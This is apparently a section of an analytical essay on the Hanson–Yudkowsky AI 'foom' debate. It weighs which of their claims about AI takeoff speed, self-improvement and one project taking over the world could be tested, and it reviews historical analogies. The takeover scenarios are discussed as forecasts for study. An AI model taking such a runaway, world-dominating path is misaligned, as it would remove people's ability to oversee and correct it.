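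News of this would bring enormous investment into the race. Hanson couldn't think of many ways to emulate a brain, so he doubted that the leader would be much more than a year ahead. The leader would then have to make its emulation cheaper, mostly through many small savings, and another group might do that better. He thought the winner might earn trillions of dollars, and that a leading nation might dominate the world as Britain once did. But he found it hard to see how anyone could get far enough ahead to take over.

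Carl Shulman objected that Google, some investment firms and the military keep secrets for months or years. Hanson answered that he had claimed only that human projects leak much more than humans did to chimpanzees. He also doubted that a project's emulations would stay loyal to it or to one another, since even twins fight (pp. 94–95).

Hanson's point about the one-year lead is weaker than it looks. An economy that doubles every month grows about four thousandfold in a year, so a firm that began growing at that rate a year before its rivals would end up far ahead of them. Hanson's scenario avoids this only if the leader spends most of that year cutting costs, while growth is still slow, and its rivals catch up before growth speeds up.

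Hanson extrapolated from earlier jumps in the growth rate to forecast an economy with a doubling time of a week to a month (p. 367). He put the chance that the pattern would not continue at between a quarter and a half (p. 24). The forecast didn't depend on which invention caused the next jump. This bothered Yudkowsky, who thought a series of drugs worth five IQ points each might lead to a doubling time of seven years, while a self-improving AI could lead to one shorter than a month (pp. 63–64). Hanson replied that his estimate covered all the possibilities together because he was unsure which invention would produce which rate (p. 65).

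In a later research proposal, Hanson distinguished emulation from two other routes: a fairly steady accumulation of software tools and a dramatic breakthrough in the architecture of minds. On 3 December, Yudkowsky had tried to describe Hanson's view of AI without emulations, while warning that he might have it wrong (pp. 275–276). In Yudkowsky's account, many specialized AIs each outdo people in one field and trade knowledge and skills. No single AI can do everything a person can, but together the AIs and their owners set off a boom across the world economy.

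Yudkowsky thought specialization on this scale was unlikely. He compared it to an economy that could manufacture toasters but not dishwashers or light bulbs (p. 277). A chess program could beat people in its own peculiar way, he argued, but an AI that did biological research as people do would need general abilities, which would let it learn many other jobs. This is a serious objection to specialized AIs but not to Hanson's main claim, because many companies could sell general AIs and still copy one another.

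Hanson's admirers have sometimes made him sound more cautious than he was. Bryan Caplan, an economist writing on Econlib in 2013, took his side and said that superintelligence, if it came, would arrive in "a gradual and decentralized manner". "Decentralized" is right, and "gradual" fits Hanson's view that designs improve in small steps. But "gradual" doesn't fit the speed he expected, since an economy that doubles every month grows sixteenfold in four months.

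According to AI Impacts, a research group, Hanson later thought AI was probably at least a century away. That is an estimate of when rapid growth would start, so it does not imply a slow takeoff.

### "Test near, apply far"

Hanson's confidence came largely from his trust in vetted abstractions. He used "abstraction" to mean a description that ignores some details of a thing to bring out others (pp. 38–40). A description of a hammer needs to include its length and head weight if the reader wants to know how hard it hits, but its color and texture if the reader wants to hang it on a wall as decoration. Neither description is deeper than the other. Hanson thought the concepts economists use to study innovation were suitable for thinking about AI.

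On 3 December Hanson summed up his rule as "Test Near, Apply Far" (pp. 270–271). He argued that people can invent new concepts far too easily, so they should test a concept where they have plenty of evidence before applying it to a distant subject such as the future of AI. If an astronomer explained the huge voids in the distant universe by inventing a new kind of matter, Hanson would want to find or make some of that matter nearby before he believed in it.

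Yudkowsky asked how anyone following this rule could have foreseen human intelligence using only concepts that had proved useful before humans existed. Hanson admitted that some observers might not have had enough evidence to do a decent job (p. 272). This admission is relevant to AI because Yudkowsky thought AI would be as new as human intelligence had been.

Yudkowsky's fuller reply came the next day (pp. 287–292). He argued that a concept can fit the past without being the only one that does. Some growth economists suppose that people form new ideas by combining old ones. A hundred ideas, taken three at a time, give 161,700 combinations, far more than anyone can explore. The model therefore predicts that progress depends on the number of explorers. But any other theory in which ideas outnumber explorers makes the same prediction, so the historical data can't show that ideas arise this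 way.

His other example was Moore's Law, the regular doubling of the computing power of chips. One can read the record as growth over time, as a result of rising investment, or as the work of researchers who think at a certain speed. All three readings fit the past about equally well, because human brains didn't get any faster during those decades. They imply different outcomes if the researchers themselves run on the latest chips, and testing them on human economies can't show which is right.

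Hanson answered that hundreds of researchers had spent decades testing growth models against data and against each other (p. 294). He also warned against making too much of the fact that some models predict explosive growth. Half of a company's models of future demand may predict earnings in the billions, but very few companies earn billions from an investment of a million (p. 299).

Yudkowsky then applied the test to Hanson's own paper on economic growth with machine workers. In the paper, labor became cheaper as computers improved, but Hanson didn't consider workers who thought faster than people. Yudkowsky asked how many new assumptions could be added to a standard model before it too became untested (p. 295). Hanson said that economists usually begin with a single quantity of labor, which combines the number of workers with their hours, training and speed. Yudkowsky objected that a hundred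 times as many people don't achieve what the original number would in a hundred times as many years. Hanson conceded that a model could reasonably treat speed differently in research (pp. 296–297).

On 8 December Yudkowsky complained that the demand for tested concepts left him with little to say (pp. 363–366). Economic models treat workers as "black boxes", and his argument was about what happens when someone opens the boxes and makes the workers' brains bigger, faster or better designed, which nobody had ever observed. Hanson thought that growth specialists were still the best judges of such models. Yudkowsky replied that all their experience was with humans (pp. 368–369).

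Yudkowsky was right that economic data can't show how a redesigned mind would behave, but the same lack of data left his own account just as untested. Hanson's rule supports his claims about companies, such as that they copy one another and converge on standards, better than it supports his claim that minds consist mostly of content. On 9 December, Hanson noted that an economic model could treat parts of minds as products that firms improve and sell. He called the question of how easily anyone could improve those parts, and how much more a mind could do with better ones, "exactly the debate we've been having" (p. 384).

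## Which claims could be tested

Hanson and Yudkowsky mixed forecasts with explanations, analogies and hunches, and later events can settle only some of these. Anyone who knows how AI developed after 2008 can find a sentence on either side that looks prophetic, so it is safer to identify the testable claims before checking how they turned out.

### Four conditions

A claim from the debate offers a fair test if:

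1. its author made it at the time;
2. he named something that people could observe;
3. he said when it would apply, or under what condition;
4. the other man expected something different.

Hanson and Yudkowsky's ebook covers about five years, so the dates of its claims need checking. For example, Hanson's remark that AI succeeds when cheaper hardware lets people "implement old methods more vigorously" (p. 497) was a forecast of the AI boom of the 2010s, but it comes from his July 2011 summary, not the 2008 exchange.

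Yudkowsky rarely gave dates, and he explained why on 18 November (pp. 19–20). Engineers can calculate the path of the first moon rocket because they understand each part precisely. For an ordinary project, it is better to ask how long similar projects took. Neither method works for something really new, and Yudkowsky thought one could then only reason about causes and reach loose conclusions. He might say that things should speed up, but not that the doubling time should halve. This modesty was reasonable, but a forecast without a date can be shown wrong only if it is tied to some other trigger. His trigger for a foom was an AI that could do AI theory, so the absence of a foom in 2015 was little evidence against his forecast.

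The two men agreed on a good deal. Hanson expected machine intelligence to make the economy grow hundreds of times faster, so rapid progress alone isn't evidence for Yudkowsky's position.

Even a claim that meets all four conditions may be a weak test if the two men's expectations were close together. If Hanson's rough odds on a sudden leap by a single AI are taken as exactly 1% for himself and 10% for Yudkowsky, a leap would favor Yudkowsky by ten to one. The arrival of advanced AI without a leap would favor Hanson by only 99 to 90, because both men would have expected that. But Yudkowsky himself called a foom "likely" (p. 235). If he meant 80%, its absence would favor Hanson by about five to one. He gave no figure there, so it is hard to say how much a gradual arrival should count against him.

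The table applies the conditions to ten claims. It leaves out how they turned out.

| Claim | Pages | What to look for | Can it be tested? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-coded knowledge won't produce intelligence (Yudkowsky) | 228–229 | Whether leading AIs rely on facts that people typed in | Yes, though Hanson was hopeful about Cyc rather than sure of it |
| AIs won't trade what they have learned (Yudkowsky) | 278–281 | Learned content from one system at work in another | Yes, once people agree on what counts as trade |
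| Improvements stay in the AI that makes them (Yudkowsky) | 280–281 | How soon rivals adopt an improvement | Only indirectly while people make most of the improvements |
| AI designs converge on shared standards (Hanson) | 339–341 | How many basic designs the leading systems use | Yes, though he gave no date |
| A 1996 desktop computer might be enough for a human-level mind (Yudkowsky) | 256–257 | Such a mind running on such a computer | Success would confirm it, but almost nothing could refute it |
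| Getting human-level intelligence from raw data and the right architecture is "pure fantasy" (Hanson) | 341 | A human-level AI that inherited no human content | Only if people agree on whether human writing is raw data |
| No AI will match people at a job like biological research without being able to learn many other jobs (Yudkowsky) | 275–278 | A human-level specialist that can't learn anything else | Yes, but Hanson may not have disagreed |
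| Emulations come before other human-level AI (Hanson) | 26 | Which arrives first | Yes, once either arrives, but he only leaned this way |
| A self-improving AI either stalls or shoots upward (Yudkowsky) | 249 | The pace of progress once an AI does most of the work of improving itself | Only after that point |
| One AI leaves everything else behind within weeks or hours (Yudkowsky) | 235, 403 | A sudden lead for one project | Only once AI can do AI theory; he would also have accepted two years |

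Yudkowsky's claim about hand-coded knowledge comes close to meeting every condition, and he proposed an experiment. He suggested replacing each English name in an AI's database with a random string of letters and seeing what the program could still do (p. 228). Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion, would play exactly as before. He thought Cyc might still count and check some simple logic, but would lose all its apparent knowledge of the real world. Hanson replied that scrambling every word a person spoke or heard would end that person's conversations too (p. 229), so they disagreed about whether the experiment measured knowledge.

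Hanson suggested that if knowing a lot matters nearly as much as Lenat thought, serious AI projects should want to import Cyc's facts and translate them into their own formats (p. 227), which would be easier to observe. But he also said nobody knew whether answering encyclopedia questions was the best ability to start with (p. 230), so Cyc's failure would weaken his case less than its success would have weakened Yudkowsky's. Cyc's failure would also show only that typing in facts is a poor way to supply content, which an AI might still need.

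The claim about specialists has a different problem, because Yudkowsky wasn't sure he had described Hanson's view correctly. An AI that becomes good at research and can also learn other jobs would be consistent with Yudkowsky's claim, but it would count against Hanson's view only if Hanson expected otherwise.

### What Yudkowsky allowed and ruled out

On 3 December Yudkowsky listed several courses that AI might take and said which of them his analysis permitted (pp. 273–276). This made his position easier to test, since a theory that rules nothing out can't fail. He permitted three:

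- Programmers with little or no deep insight build a mind that is duller than they are but much faster. Its improvements begin to produce more improvements, and it climbs to the level of a very smart human. It then comes to understand intelligence and shoots far beyond people.
- Programmers with partial insight build a mind that does many tasks very well but can't really redesign itself. The researchers push it upward, perhaps quite smoothly, as far as average human ability. It already uses a huge amount of hardware, or gains little from more, so a hundred times as much wouldn't set off a foom.
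- Programmers with strong insight deliberately build a mind that can prove its changes to itself are safe. Their insight speeds its progress, and the need for precision slows it. Yudkowsky saw no other way to make an AI friendly.

He thought the smooth rise was unlikely and said that it would count as a hit against him "to some degree" (p. 275).

He also described three courses that shouldn't happen:

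- An AI that makes haphazard changes to itself climbs from stupidity to the level of a very smart human and then stops.
- Researchers push an AI that mostly doesn't modify itself past average human ability, past the smartest people and somewhat beyond. It never comes to understand its own workings, and it just goes on improving smoothly.
- Many specialized AIs trade skills and knowledge, and the whole economy takes off together. This was his version of Hanson's forecast.

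The smooth rise in AI ability that Yudkowsky permitted and the one he ruled out differ only above the level of an average person, so nobody could tell them apart while AI was still below it. Whether AI has reached that level also depends on how one measures general ability. If an AI proves theorems better than any mathematician but can't run a small shop, Yudkowsky's supporters could say it hasn't reached average human ability, while his critics could say it passed that point long ago.

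He also didn't say how long a smooth rise past the smartest people would have to last before it refuted him. He accepted that a foom could take two years, so he could explain a few months of steady progress above that level, but five years would be hard for him to explain.

It is also unclear how much a smooth rise to average human ability should count against Yudkowsky, because he gave no probability for it. If, hypothetically, he had given it a 20% chance and Hanson 80%, the outcome would favor Hanson by four to one. If Yudkowsky had said 40%, it would favor Hanson by only two to one. Still, Yudkowsky said in advance that this outcome would count against him, which makes the passage easier to hold its author to than most others in the debate.

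### The 1996 desktop computer

Yudkowsky made his hardware estimate in a comment on 2 December (pp. 256–257). In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec had forecast how powerful computers would be in 2008 and calculated that supercomputers would by then match a human brain. Yudkowsky thought Moravec was about right on the hardware but had overestimated how much computing power a mind needs. He suspected that someone could build a mind roughly as capable as a person's on an ordinary desktop computer from 2008, or perhaps even 1996, and that a superintelligence might manage with much less.

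He reasoned that evolution had designed the brain badly, and that its slow neurons must force it to use very wasteful methods. He called the figure a "very rough eyeball estimate" with no real numbers behind it.

Yudkowsky's estimate is about what is possible, so it wouldn't be refuted if a company spent billions of dollars on computers and built an AI as capable as a person. That would show that billions are enough, but a far cheaper program might still exist that nobody has found. To refute the estimate, someone would have to prove that no program small and fast enough for a 1996 desktop could think as well as a person, and nobody knows how to prove anything like that. Long, well-funded efforts to make AI cheaper could make the estimate less believable if they kept falling far short, but they couldn't rule it out.

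His statement that a well-designed mind would need less data and computing than a person (p. 402) is protected from refutation in the same way, because if an AI needs far more, he can say that it isn't well designed.

A related forecast is easier to test. Yudkowsky wrote in 2008 that computer hardware was far ahead of AI theory (p. 266), and in 2013 that he expected AI to be mostly about algorithms rather than lots of hardware (p. 628). These statements are about what AI researchers lacked, so they lose support if researchers succeed mainly by using more computers. In *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, the pseudonymous blogger 1a3orn (2023) quoted a later remark in which Yudkowsky blamed the heavy use of computing on researchers' cognitive limits rather than on a basic fact of computer science. That explanation is consistent with the claim about the desktop, but it doesn't support the forecast,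 which was about those same researchers.

Some readers of 1a3orn's post defended Yudkowsky by pointing out that training an AI takes much more computing than running it. By 2023 a laptop could run a small language model that had needed a far larger machine to train. 1a3orn answered that such a model no longer learns and falls well short of a person, so running it on a 2023 computer is far from running a human-level mind on a 2008 one. This seems right, though it only shows that nobody had confirmed Yudkowsky's estimate.

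### "Few" and "mostly"

Claims about "a few deep insights" were central to the debate, but they can't be tested as they stand because neither Hanson nor Yudkowsky had a reliable way to count insights.

Hanson came closest to a testable claim on 7 December, when he imagined a series of twenty insights, each making a system twice as effective and so just able to find the next one (p. 355). Together they would improve the system about a millionfold, which he said was nowhere near enough to take over the world. But the sixty doublings he thought a takeover would need could come from sixty insights that each double a system's power, or from six that each multiply it by a thousand. The number of insights could therefore seem to support either Hanson, who expected many, or Yudkowsky, who expected a few, even though the total improvement is about the same.

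Real inventions are no easier to count. In 2017 researchers at Google introduced the transformer, the design behind most language models. Its main component is attention, a method that earlier systems had used as an addition. The transformer could be counted as a single deep insight or as the latest of many modest steps. Hanson also expected a few insights of wide scope among many small ones (p. 144), so one big discovery wouldn't refute him. Yudkowsky expected years of ordinary programming before a foom, so a long list of small improvements wouldn't refute him either.

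Yudkowsky's statement that intelligence is mostly about architecture (p. 406) is hard to test because of the word "mostly". A test would have to divide the credit for an AI's ability between its architecture and its content, and often there is no single way to do this. Suppose an AI's ability is the quality of its architecture multiplied by the amount of its content, and both rise from 1 to 10, so its ability rises from 1 to 100. If the architecture improves first, it adds 9 points and the content then adds 90. If the content increases first, the figures are reversed. Architecture therefore accounts for either 9% or 91% of the same gain, depending only on the order.

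Experiments can answer narrower questions, such as how far a company would fall behind if it had its rival's data but an older design, or its rival's design but only a tenth of the data. Hanson and Yudkowsky didn't put their disagreement in this form, so any such experiment tests someone else's version of their claims.

### Who would have been more surprised?

In 2023, 1a3orn scored the debate by asking whether someone who had believed Hanson or someone who had believed Yudkowsky would have been more surprised by the previous fifteen years. To avoid cherry-picking predictions, 1a3orn used only the ebook and scored only claims that already had strong evidence for or against them. The method can handle forecasts made without numbers, but the scorer has to guess how confident each man was.

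Hanson had once measured his own surprise in a similar way. When Yudkowsky asked how surprised he would be if the historical pattern of growth didn't continue, Hanson answered "only one or two bits" (p. 24). An event with a probability of one half carries one bit of surprise, and one with a probability of one quarter carries two.

1a3orn found five claims fairly easy to judge. 1a3orn sided with Yudkowsky on Cyc and on AI arriving before emulations, but gave the latter little weight because both men had been so unsure about timing. 1a3orn sided with Hanson on the other three: people could reuse one AI's learned content in another, improvements to one project helped others, and computing power mattered far more than Yudkowsky had expected.

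The value of human content was harder to judge. AlphaGo Zero, a program that mastered the board game Go without studying human games, supported Yudkowsky's view. Language models, which learn from much of what people have written, supported Hanson's. 1a3orn thought Hanson came out slightly ahead if language models were the better guide to future AI, but wasn't sure that they were.

1a3orn concluded that Hanson had probably done "a little better", and could see a case for anything from a draw to a clear Hanson win. 1a3orn also thought Hanson's advice to rely on concepts with a record of successful prediction had held up well.

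The three-to-two score on the easier claims would become a two-two tie if the reuse of learned content and the spread of improvements were counted as one issue, and 1a3orn noted that one mirrors the other. The verdict on computing power also relies heavily on what Hanson wrote in 2011 and Yudkowsky in 2013, so it is less informative about the 2008 exchange.

Readers disputed several of the judgments, most of all the one on trading learned content. 1a3orn had argued that people can sometimes combine two neural networks simply by averaging the numbers they have learned. Some commenters would have decided this claim in Yudkowsky's favor, saying that averaging works only if the two networks start out the same and share their early training, and that developers mostly train new systems from scratch. Others answered that hobbyists were already passing abilities from a strong language model to a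 weaker one by training the weaker one on text the stronger one had generated. It is unclear from Yudkowsky's 2008 wording whether this counts as trading learned content or only as supplying new data.

1a3orn also conceded that AIs were not yet trading anything themselves, and that people were moving content between them. Yudkowsky's claim about trade among AIs was therefore arguably untested. But he had supported it by pointing to what programmers in 2008 couldn't buy and plug into their own systems (p. 278), and a change in what programmers can get weakens that support.

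Another commenter thought 1a3orn had read Hanson too kindly. The commenter took Hanson's admiration for Cyc as a sign that he expected AI to need a lot of separate engineering for different skills, in which case the success of large neural networks should have greatly surprised him. 1a3orn, following a remark by OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman, attributed GPT-4's improvement over GPT-3 to a hundred small changes, which fits Hanson's view. A critic attributed it mostly to much more computing power and the engineering needed to use it, with hardly any new ideas.

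A later review on the same page contrasted forecasters, who predict the future accurately, with astrologers, who write things that people will later read as correct predictions. The reviewer suggested that a prediction may have been astrology if people still argue about what it meant after its time has passed. This is too harsh on the debate as a whole, since hardly anyone disputes the result on Cyc, but it fits the argument about insights rather well.

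### Yudkowsky's verdict on himself

Yudkowsky had already reached the opposite conclusion in 2021. In written discussions with other AI safety researchers, he said that his arguments had matched later events better than Hanson's had. His main example was GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI had released the year before. After learning to predict the next piece of a text, it could translate, answer questions and write simple programs.

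In the passage that 1a3orn quoted, Yudkowsky told the researcher Richard Ngo that Hanson "did not think something like GPT-3 should exist", because Hanson expected AIs to need separate training for many different subjects. Yudkowsky said he had argued against this by pointing out that people have a visual cortex but no "Car Design Cortex", yet they design cars. His point was that a general ability to learn can produce skills that evolution never prepared anyone for.

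1a3orn searched the ebook for "car", "automobile" and "cortex" and couldn't find the argument about simple designs. The nearest passage is Yudkowsky's comparison with an economy that can make only toasters (p. 277), but there he was describing how widely an AI's abilities would range, not how simple its design would be. He may still have made the argument in other words, in comments the ebook leaves out, or elsewhere. But without a text from the time, the claim can't count as a prediction.

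Yudkowsky credited Dario Amodei, not himself, with foreseeing GPT-3. Amodei had worked on it at OpenAI and had expected larger networks of the same kind to keep improving. Yudkowsky also admitted that GPT-3 had a simpler design and more general abilities than his own side of the argument had implied. He argued that this outcome was even further from Hanson's position than his own position was.

That is a fair way to compare two wrong forecasts, but the result depends on the question. If Yudkowsky described Hanson's view correctly, GPT-3 was closer to Yudkowsky's view on whether one system can learn many subjects. But it learned from an enormous amount of human writing, which brings it closer to Hanson's view on how much an AI has to inherit from people.

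## Historical evidence: evolution, economic growth and earlier projects

Hanson and Yudkowsky had no advanced AI to observe in 2008, so they argued from history. They returned most often to the evolution of the human brain, the growth of the world economy, and three computing projects: Douglas Engelbart's laboratory, a self-modifying program called Eurisko, and Cyc. Cyc was still under construction, but both men knew how the other cases had turned out and could fit their theories to the outcomes. Those cases are therefore weaker evidence than a successful forecast would be. (Page numbers again refer to the ebook of Hanson and Yudkowsky.)

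### Human brains and chimpanzee brains

The ancestors of humans and chimpanzees separated only a few million years ago. By Yudkowsky's figures, a human brain is about four times as large as a chimpanzee's (p. 293). It is about three times as large as expected for a primate of human size, and the prefrontal cortex, an area important for planning, is six times as large (p. 244). He thought this fairly modest enlargement had produced an enormous increase in ability.

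Yudkowsky used the comparison to argue against diminishing returns. If each step up in intelligence had taken evolution ten times as much work as the one before, brains would have improved quickly at first and then hardly at all. But the step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the step from *Homo habilis* to *Homo erectus*. If natural selection worked at a roughly constant rate, better brain designs did not become much harder to find, at least up to the human level. He saw this as a reason to doubt that a self-improving AI would slow to a pace convenient for people.

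Hanson replied that a factor of four was far too little to show this. He asked whether anyone had published such a result, which he thought worth publishing (pp. 292–294). Yudkowsky didn't know of anyone who had, and said he didn't know the field well enough to say how many more genes a human brain needs. He granted that selection on brain genes had become stronger in human ancestors, though nowhere near a thousand times stronger. Even a smaller increase weakens his argument. If the pressure doubled at each step and the steps took equally long, each step took twice as much selection as the last, so returns were diminishing.

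Brain size also measures only evolution's input. Calculating a return requires a measure of output too, and Yudkowsky's was roughly how impressive human inventions are. Most of those inventions are recent. People with brains about as large as today's lived for well over 100,000 years before anyone farmed. An observer comparing them with chimpanzees then would have seen fire and better stone tools, but no cities or rockets.

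Hanson attributed the gap between humans and chimpanzees to culture, though he didn't explain this in detail until July 2011 (p. 495). Chimpanzees pass on a few habits, but humans had language, which let them pass on habits precisely. Humans also had free hands and roamed widely, which gave them more uses for what they learned. Hanson thought that culture brings only minor benefits until a species has enough of the traits that support it, and that humans happened to cross that threshold. On this account, human success required no great advance in brain architecture.

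Later research fits parts of both accounts. In 2009 the neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel and her colleagues reported that a human brain has about 86 billion neurons, roughly what one would expect in an ordinary primate brain enlarged to human size. This counts somewhat against Yudkowsky's 2013 claim that most of the differences between humans and chimpanzees were "almost certainly algorithmic" (p. 613), but it doesn't refute it, because one can learn little from a neuron count about how the neurons are connected. The finding also gives some support to his claim about returns, since enlarging the same basic design apparently brought further benefits.

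Research on cultural evolution supports Hanson's emphasis on learning from others. In 2007 Esther Herrmann and colleagues gave the same tests to chimpanzees and two-year-old children. The children did about as well as the chimpanzees on problems about space, quantities and causes, but were much better at learning by watching others. In 2012 Lewis Dean and colleagues gave groups of children and chimpanzees a puzzle box with three stages. The children showed and told one another what to do, and many of them reached the last stage, but hardly any chimpanzees did.

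However, a talent for learning from others is still a feature of the brain, and chimpanzees don't acquire it however they are raised, so Yudkowsky could count it as architecture. Comparing humans with chimpanzees shows that a modest biological change can eventually produce an enormous gap, but it doesn't show whether the change improved reasoning in general or mainly the ability to copy.

Yudkowsky also used chimpanzees to argue about locality. On 23 November he wrote a dialogue set at the dawn of humanity, in which a skeptic doubts that humans will leave other animals behind (pp. 120–128). The skeptic appeals to comparative advantage, the principle that two parties can gain from trade even if one is worse at everything. He expects chimpanzees to be 95% as good as humans at trading ideas because they share 95% of their genes with humans, but chimpanzees can't trade ideas at all.

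Hanson blamed the genetic barrier between species. Yudkowsky replied that people would face a similar barrier with AI, since nobody can install a better algorithm in a human cortex (p. 129). That is a good reason to expect people to fall behind AIs, but it doesn't imply that one AI will leave the others behind, because AIs may be able to install each other's improvements.

### Three jumps in economic growth

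Hanson preferred to compare AI with earlier changes in the rate of economic growth. *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson 1998) used estimates of world output that the economist Brad DeLong had derived mostly from population figures. This method is reasonable for most of history, because people lived near subsistence and greater output mainly meant more people. Hanson replaced the oldest estimates with newer ones based on genetics, which gave him 54 data points covering two million years. He then looked for a small number of eras, each with its own steady doubling time, that would reproduce the data.

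| Era | Doubling time | When it became dominant | Speedup over the previous era |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | About 2 million BC | About 150 times, compared with the growth of animal brains |
| Farming | 909 years | About 4900 BC | About 250 times |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 | About 140 times |

The model dates industry to 2020, long after factories had spread, because it blends the old and new kinds of growth slowly and uses the date when the new kind accounts for half of the economy. Hanson also tried adding four eras together, which fitted the data almost as well. That version gives industry a doubling time of 15 years, but it needs an extra era, with a doubling time of 58 years, that Hanson found hard to interpret.

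Hanson assumed that the next era would bring a speedup like the earlier ones. A doubling time of 6.3 years would then fall to between 1.3 and 2.3 weeks. In *Economics Of The Singularity*, a June 2008 article in IEEE Spectrum, he started from 15 years, gave past speedups of 60 to 250 times, and forecast a doubling time of a week to a month, which he repeated in the debate. Those figures give three weeks to three months. The two forecasts differ because they rely on different curves that fit the past about equally well, so the forecast is less precise than it looks, though growth at either speed would be unprecedented.

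Hanson estimated the date of the next jump by counting how many times the economy had doubled in each era. It doubled nine times under hunting, seven under farming and, by 2008, ten under industry, which suggested that another jump was already overdue. Animal brains doubled 16 times before humans appeared, and an industrial era of 16 doublings would last until about 2075. These dates are very uncertain because they are based on so few eras.

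The early population figures are also uncertain. For the period back to 10,000 BC, DeLong relied on a 1978 book by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones. What We Owe the Future's *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023) describes the book's method as educated guesswork, and there is even less evidence for earlier periods. Hanson assumed that about 10,000 protohumans lived two million years ago and that about four million people were alive when farming began. But DeLong (2026), in *WEEK 2*, the outline of a course in economic history, puts the number of foragers at 10,000 only 75,000 years ago. If that is correct and the population had reached four million by 10,000 years ago, it doubled about every 7,500 years, not every 224,000. Farming would then have made growth about eight times faster instead of 250 times. DeLong's low figure might reflect a temporary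 crash in numbers, but Hanson's estimates for his first two eras depend on a few guesses.

Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* points out that the rapid growth of the last two centuries could be a new mode of growth or the latest part of one continuous acceleration. The economist David Roodman explored continuous acceleration in Coefficient Giving's *Modeling the Human Trajectory*. A comment on *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity*, apparently by Roodman, estimates that since 10,000 BC, a tenfold increase in the size of the economy has gone with growth about three and a half times as fast. Growth would then speed up as the economy expands, without a rare invention to start a new mode. The recent slowdown in growth doesn't fit this pattern well, though Roodman notes that earlier slowdowns ended in bursts of innovation.

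Hanson and Yudkowsky both expected very fast growth, so the growth record matters more for locality than for speed. Hanson noted that the gains had spread more widely with each jump. Early humans displaced their closest relatives, whereas latecomers to farming and industry could copy the pioneers and still do well. He thought this was mainly because information leaked more easily as people shared more standards (pp. 14, 501).

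Yudkowsky, by contrast, counted only two earlier cases in which something had taken over the world: the origin of life and the rise of the human brain (pp. 11, 29–36). The first molecule that could copy itself had no partners to trade with, and everything now alive descends from it. Both cases ended with one winner, while farming and industry ended with many. The growth data can't show which pattern AI will follow, because that depends on how easily one AI can copy another.

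### Five events in the fossil record

Hanson also tried to test Yudkowsky's theory against history (pp. 67–69). He reasoned that if changes to the protected levels had sped up history, the largest speedups should have come with natural selection and human culture, and the next largest with cells, sex, writing and science.

He compared this ranking with the five main events in the fossil record:

- the first cells, 3.8 billion years ago
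- bacteria that formed long filaments, 3.5 billion years ago
- single cells with a nucleus, 1.8 billion years ago
- organisms with a nucleus that reproduced sexually, 1.1 billion years ago
- animals, 0.6 billion years ago

Only cells and sex were on Yudkowsky's list, both in the second rank. The more recent evidence didn't fit his theory much better. Farming and industry seem to have sped up growth about as much as the arrival of humans did, although the theory implied that humans should have made a much bigger difference. Writing appeared at roughly the same time as farming, but few people could write, and Hanson doubted that it had helped farming much. He conceded that the fossil record was too poor for a strict test.

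Yudkowsky objected in November that population and fossils measure the wrong thing (pp. 72–77). He imagined a new kind of wolf that is 20% better at hunting but burns 10% more energy. It would replace the old kind, but if the supply of rabbits is fixed, a forest that fed 100 old wolves could feed only 91 new ones. He would rather measure how quickly new adaptations replace old ones, or how complex an organism natural selection can maintain. He expected sex to have increased both, but neither change would necessarily show up in fossils.

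Yudkowsky's point about wolves is right, but if improvements in how evolution works needn't produce a visible speedup, the fossil record can't support his theory either. Hanson had already asked why anyone should worry that a future change at the protected level would cause a speedup if past changes hadn't (p. 71). Yudkowsky's answer depended on his argument that an AI would complete a feedback loop that had never existed, and the fossil record can't confirm that.

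### Engelbart's laboratory

Engelbart's laboratory was a closer precedent, because its members deliberately used their tools to build better ones. In 1962 he published a plan for using computers to make people better at solving problems. In 1968 his team demonstrated the results to a thousand computer professionals in San Francisco. It was the first public demonstration of a computer mouse, and the team also showed video conferencing, email and linked text, which is the idea behind the web.

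Hanson considered Engelbart's project close to an ideal test of UberTool (pp. 6–10). Engelbart understood earlier than almost anyone what computers could do for the people who program them, and he led a skilled team for years. Yet his tools didn't seem to make the team radically more productive, even at improving the tools. He lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and his team dispersed.

On 26 November Yudkowsky used rough numbers to illustrate his objection that a mouse leaves its user's brain unchanged (pp. 166–174). If Engelbart thought a word processor would make a writer 20% more productive, but overestimated tenfold how much of the work of writing consists of fighting with a typewriter, the real gain would be 2%. The rest of the work, coming up with good sentences and arguments, happens in the brain, where a mouse can't help. Yudkowsky wrote that things might have gone differently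 if each click of the mouse had raised Engelbart's IQ by a point (p. 156).

Hanson found it hard to believe that computers had made office workers, especially those who write software, only slightly more productive (p. 159). Yudkowsky answered that a faster way to do office work is valuable, but it starts a chain reaction only if people use the time they save to make better tools, which then save them more time. He doubted that computer science would be very far behind if nobody had invented the mouse (p. 160).

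He also explained why a laboratory like Engelbart's couldn't have pulled ahead even with better tools. Such a group gets most of its technology from outside. If it creates only 1% of the progress it uses, making its staff 50% more productive speeds up its overall progress by 0.5% (p. 172). If it created 60% of that progress, the same productivity gain would speed up its overall progress by 30%.

This calculation also supports Hanson. An AI company that buys its chips and electricity and takes most of its ideas from other people's research is in much the same position as Engelbart. Yudkowsky accepted the condition and wrote that a foom must absorb as much of the work that drives it as possible (p. 173). He expected an AI to do this because it could take over the intellectual work of outsiders, which Engelbart's computer mouse could not do.

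Both theories therefore predicted that Engelbart's team wouldn't pull far ahead of the rest of the world, so the outcome doesn't favor either of them. It does show that a group can have the right idea years before everyone else and still fail to keep the benefits. That lesson is a little uncertain, because the team lost its funding and so had only a limited chance to compound its gains.

### Eurisko

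The best example Yudkowsky knew of a program that improved the way it worked was Eurisko, which Douglas Lenat wrote before he started Cyc. Eurisko searched for good designs using heuristics, or rules of thumb, one of which was to investigate extreme cases. When designing a fleet of warships, for example, it could try a fleet made up entirely of tiny ships and another with a single huge one.

Eurisko was unusual because it could apply heuristics to other heuristics. It began with the rule about extreme cases and later replaced it with a rule to investigate cases close to the extremes (p. 154). It could also revise the rules it used for revising rules. Most of the design work went into finding a way to write heuristics that could modify one another without constantly breaking.

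Lenat used Eurisko to design computer chips and to build fleets for *Traveller*, a war game set in space. Eurisko's fleet won a championship, although the program had never played against a person before. Lenat weeded out bad heuristics by hand and later gave himself about 60% of the credit for the victory.

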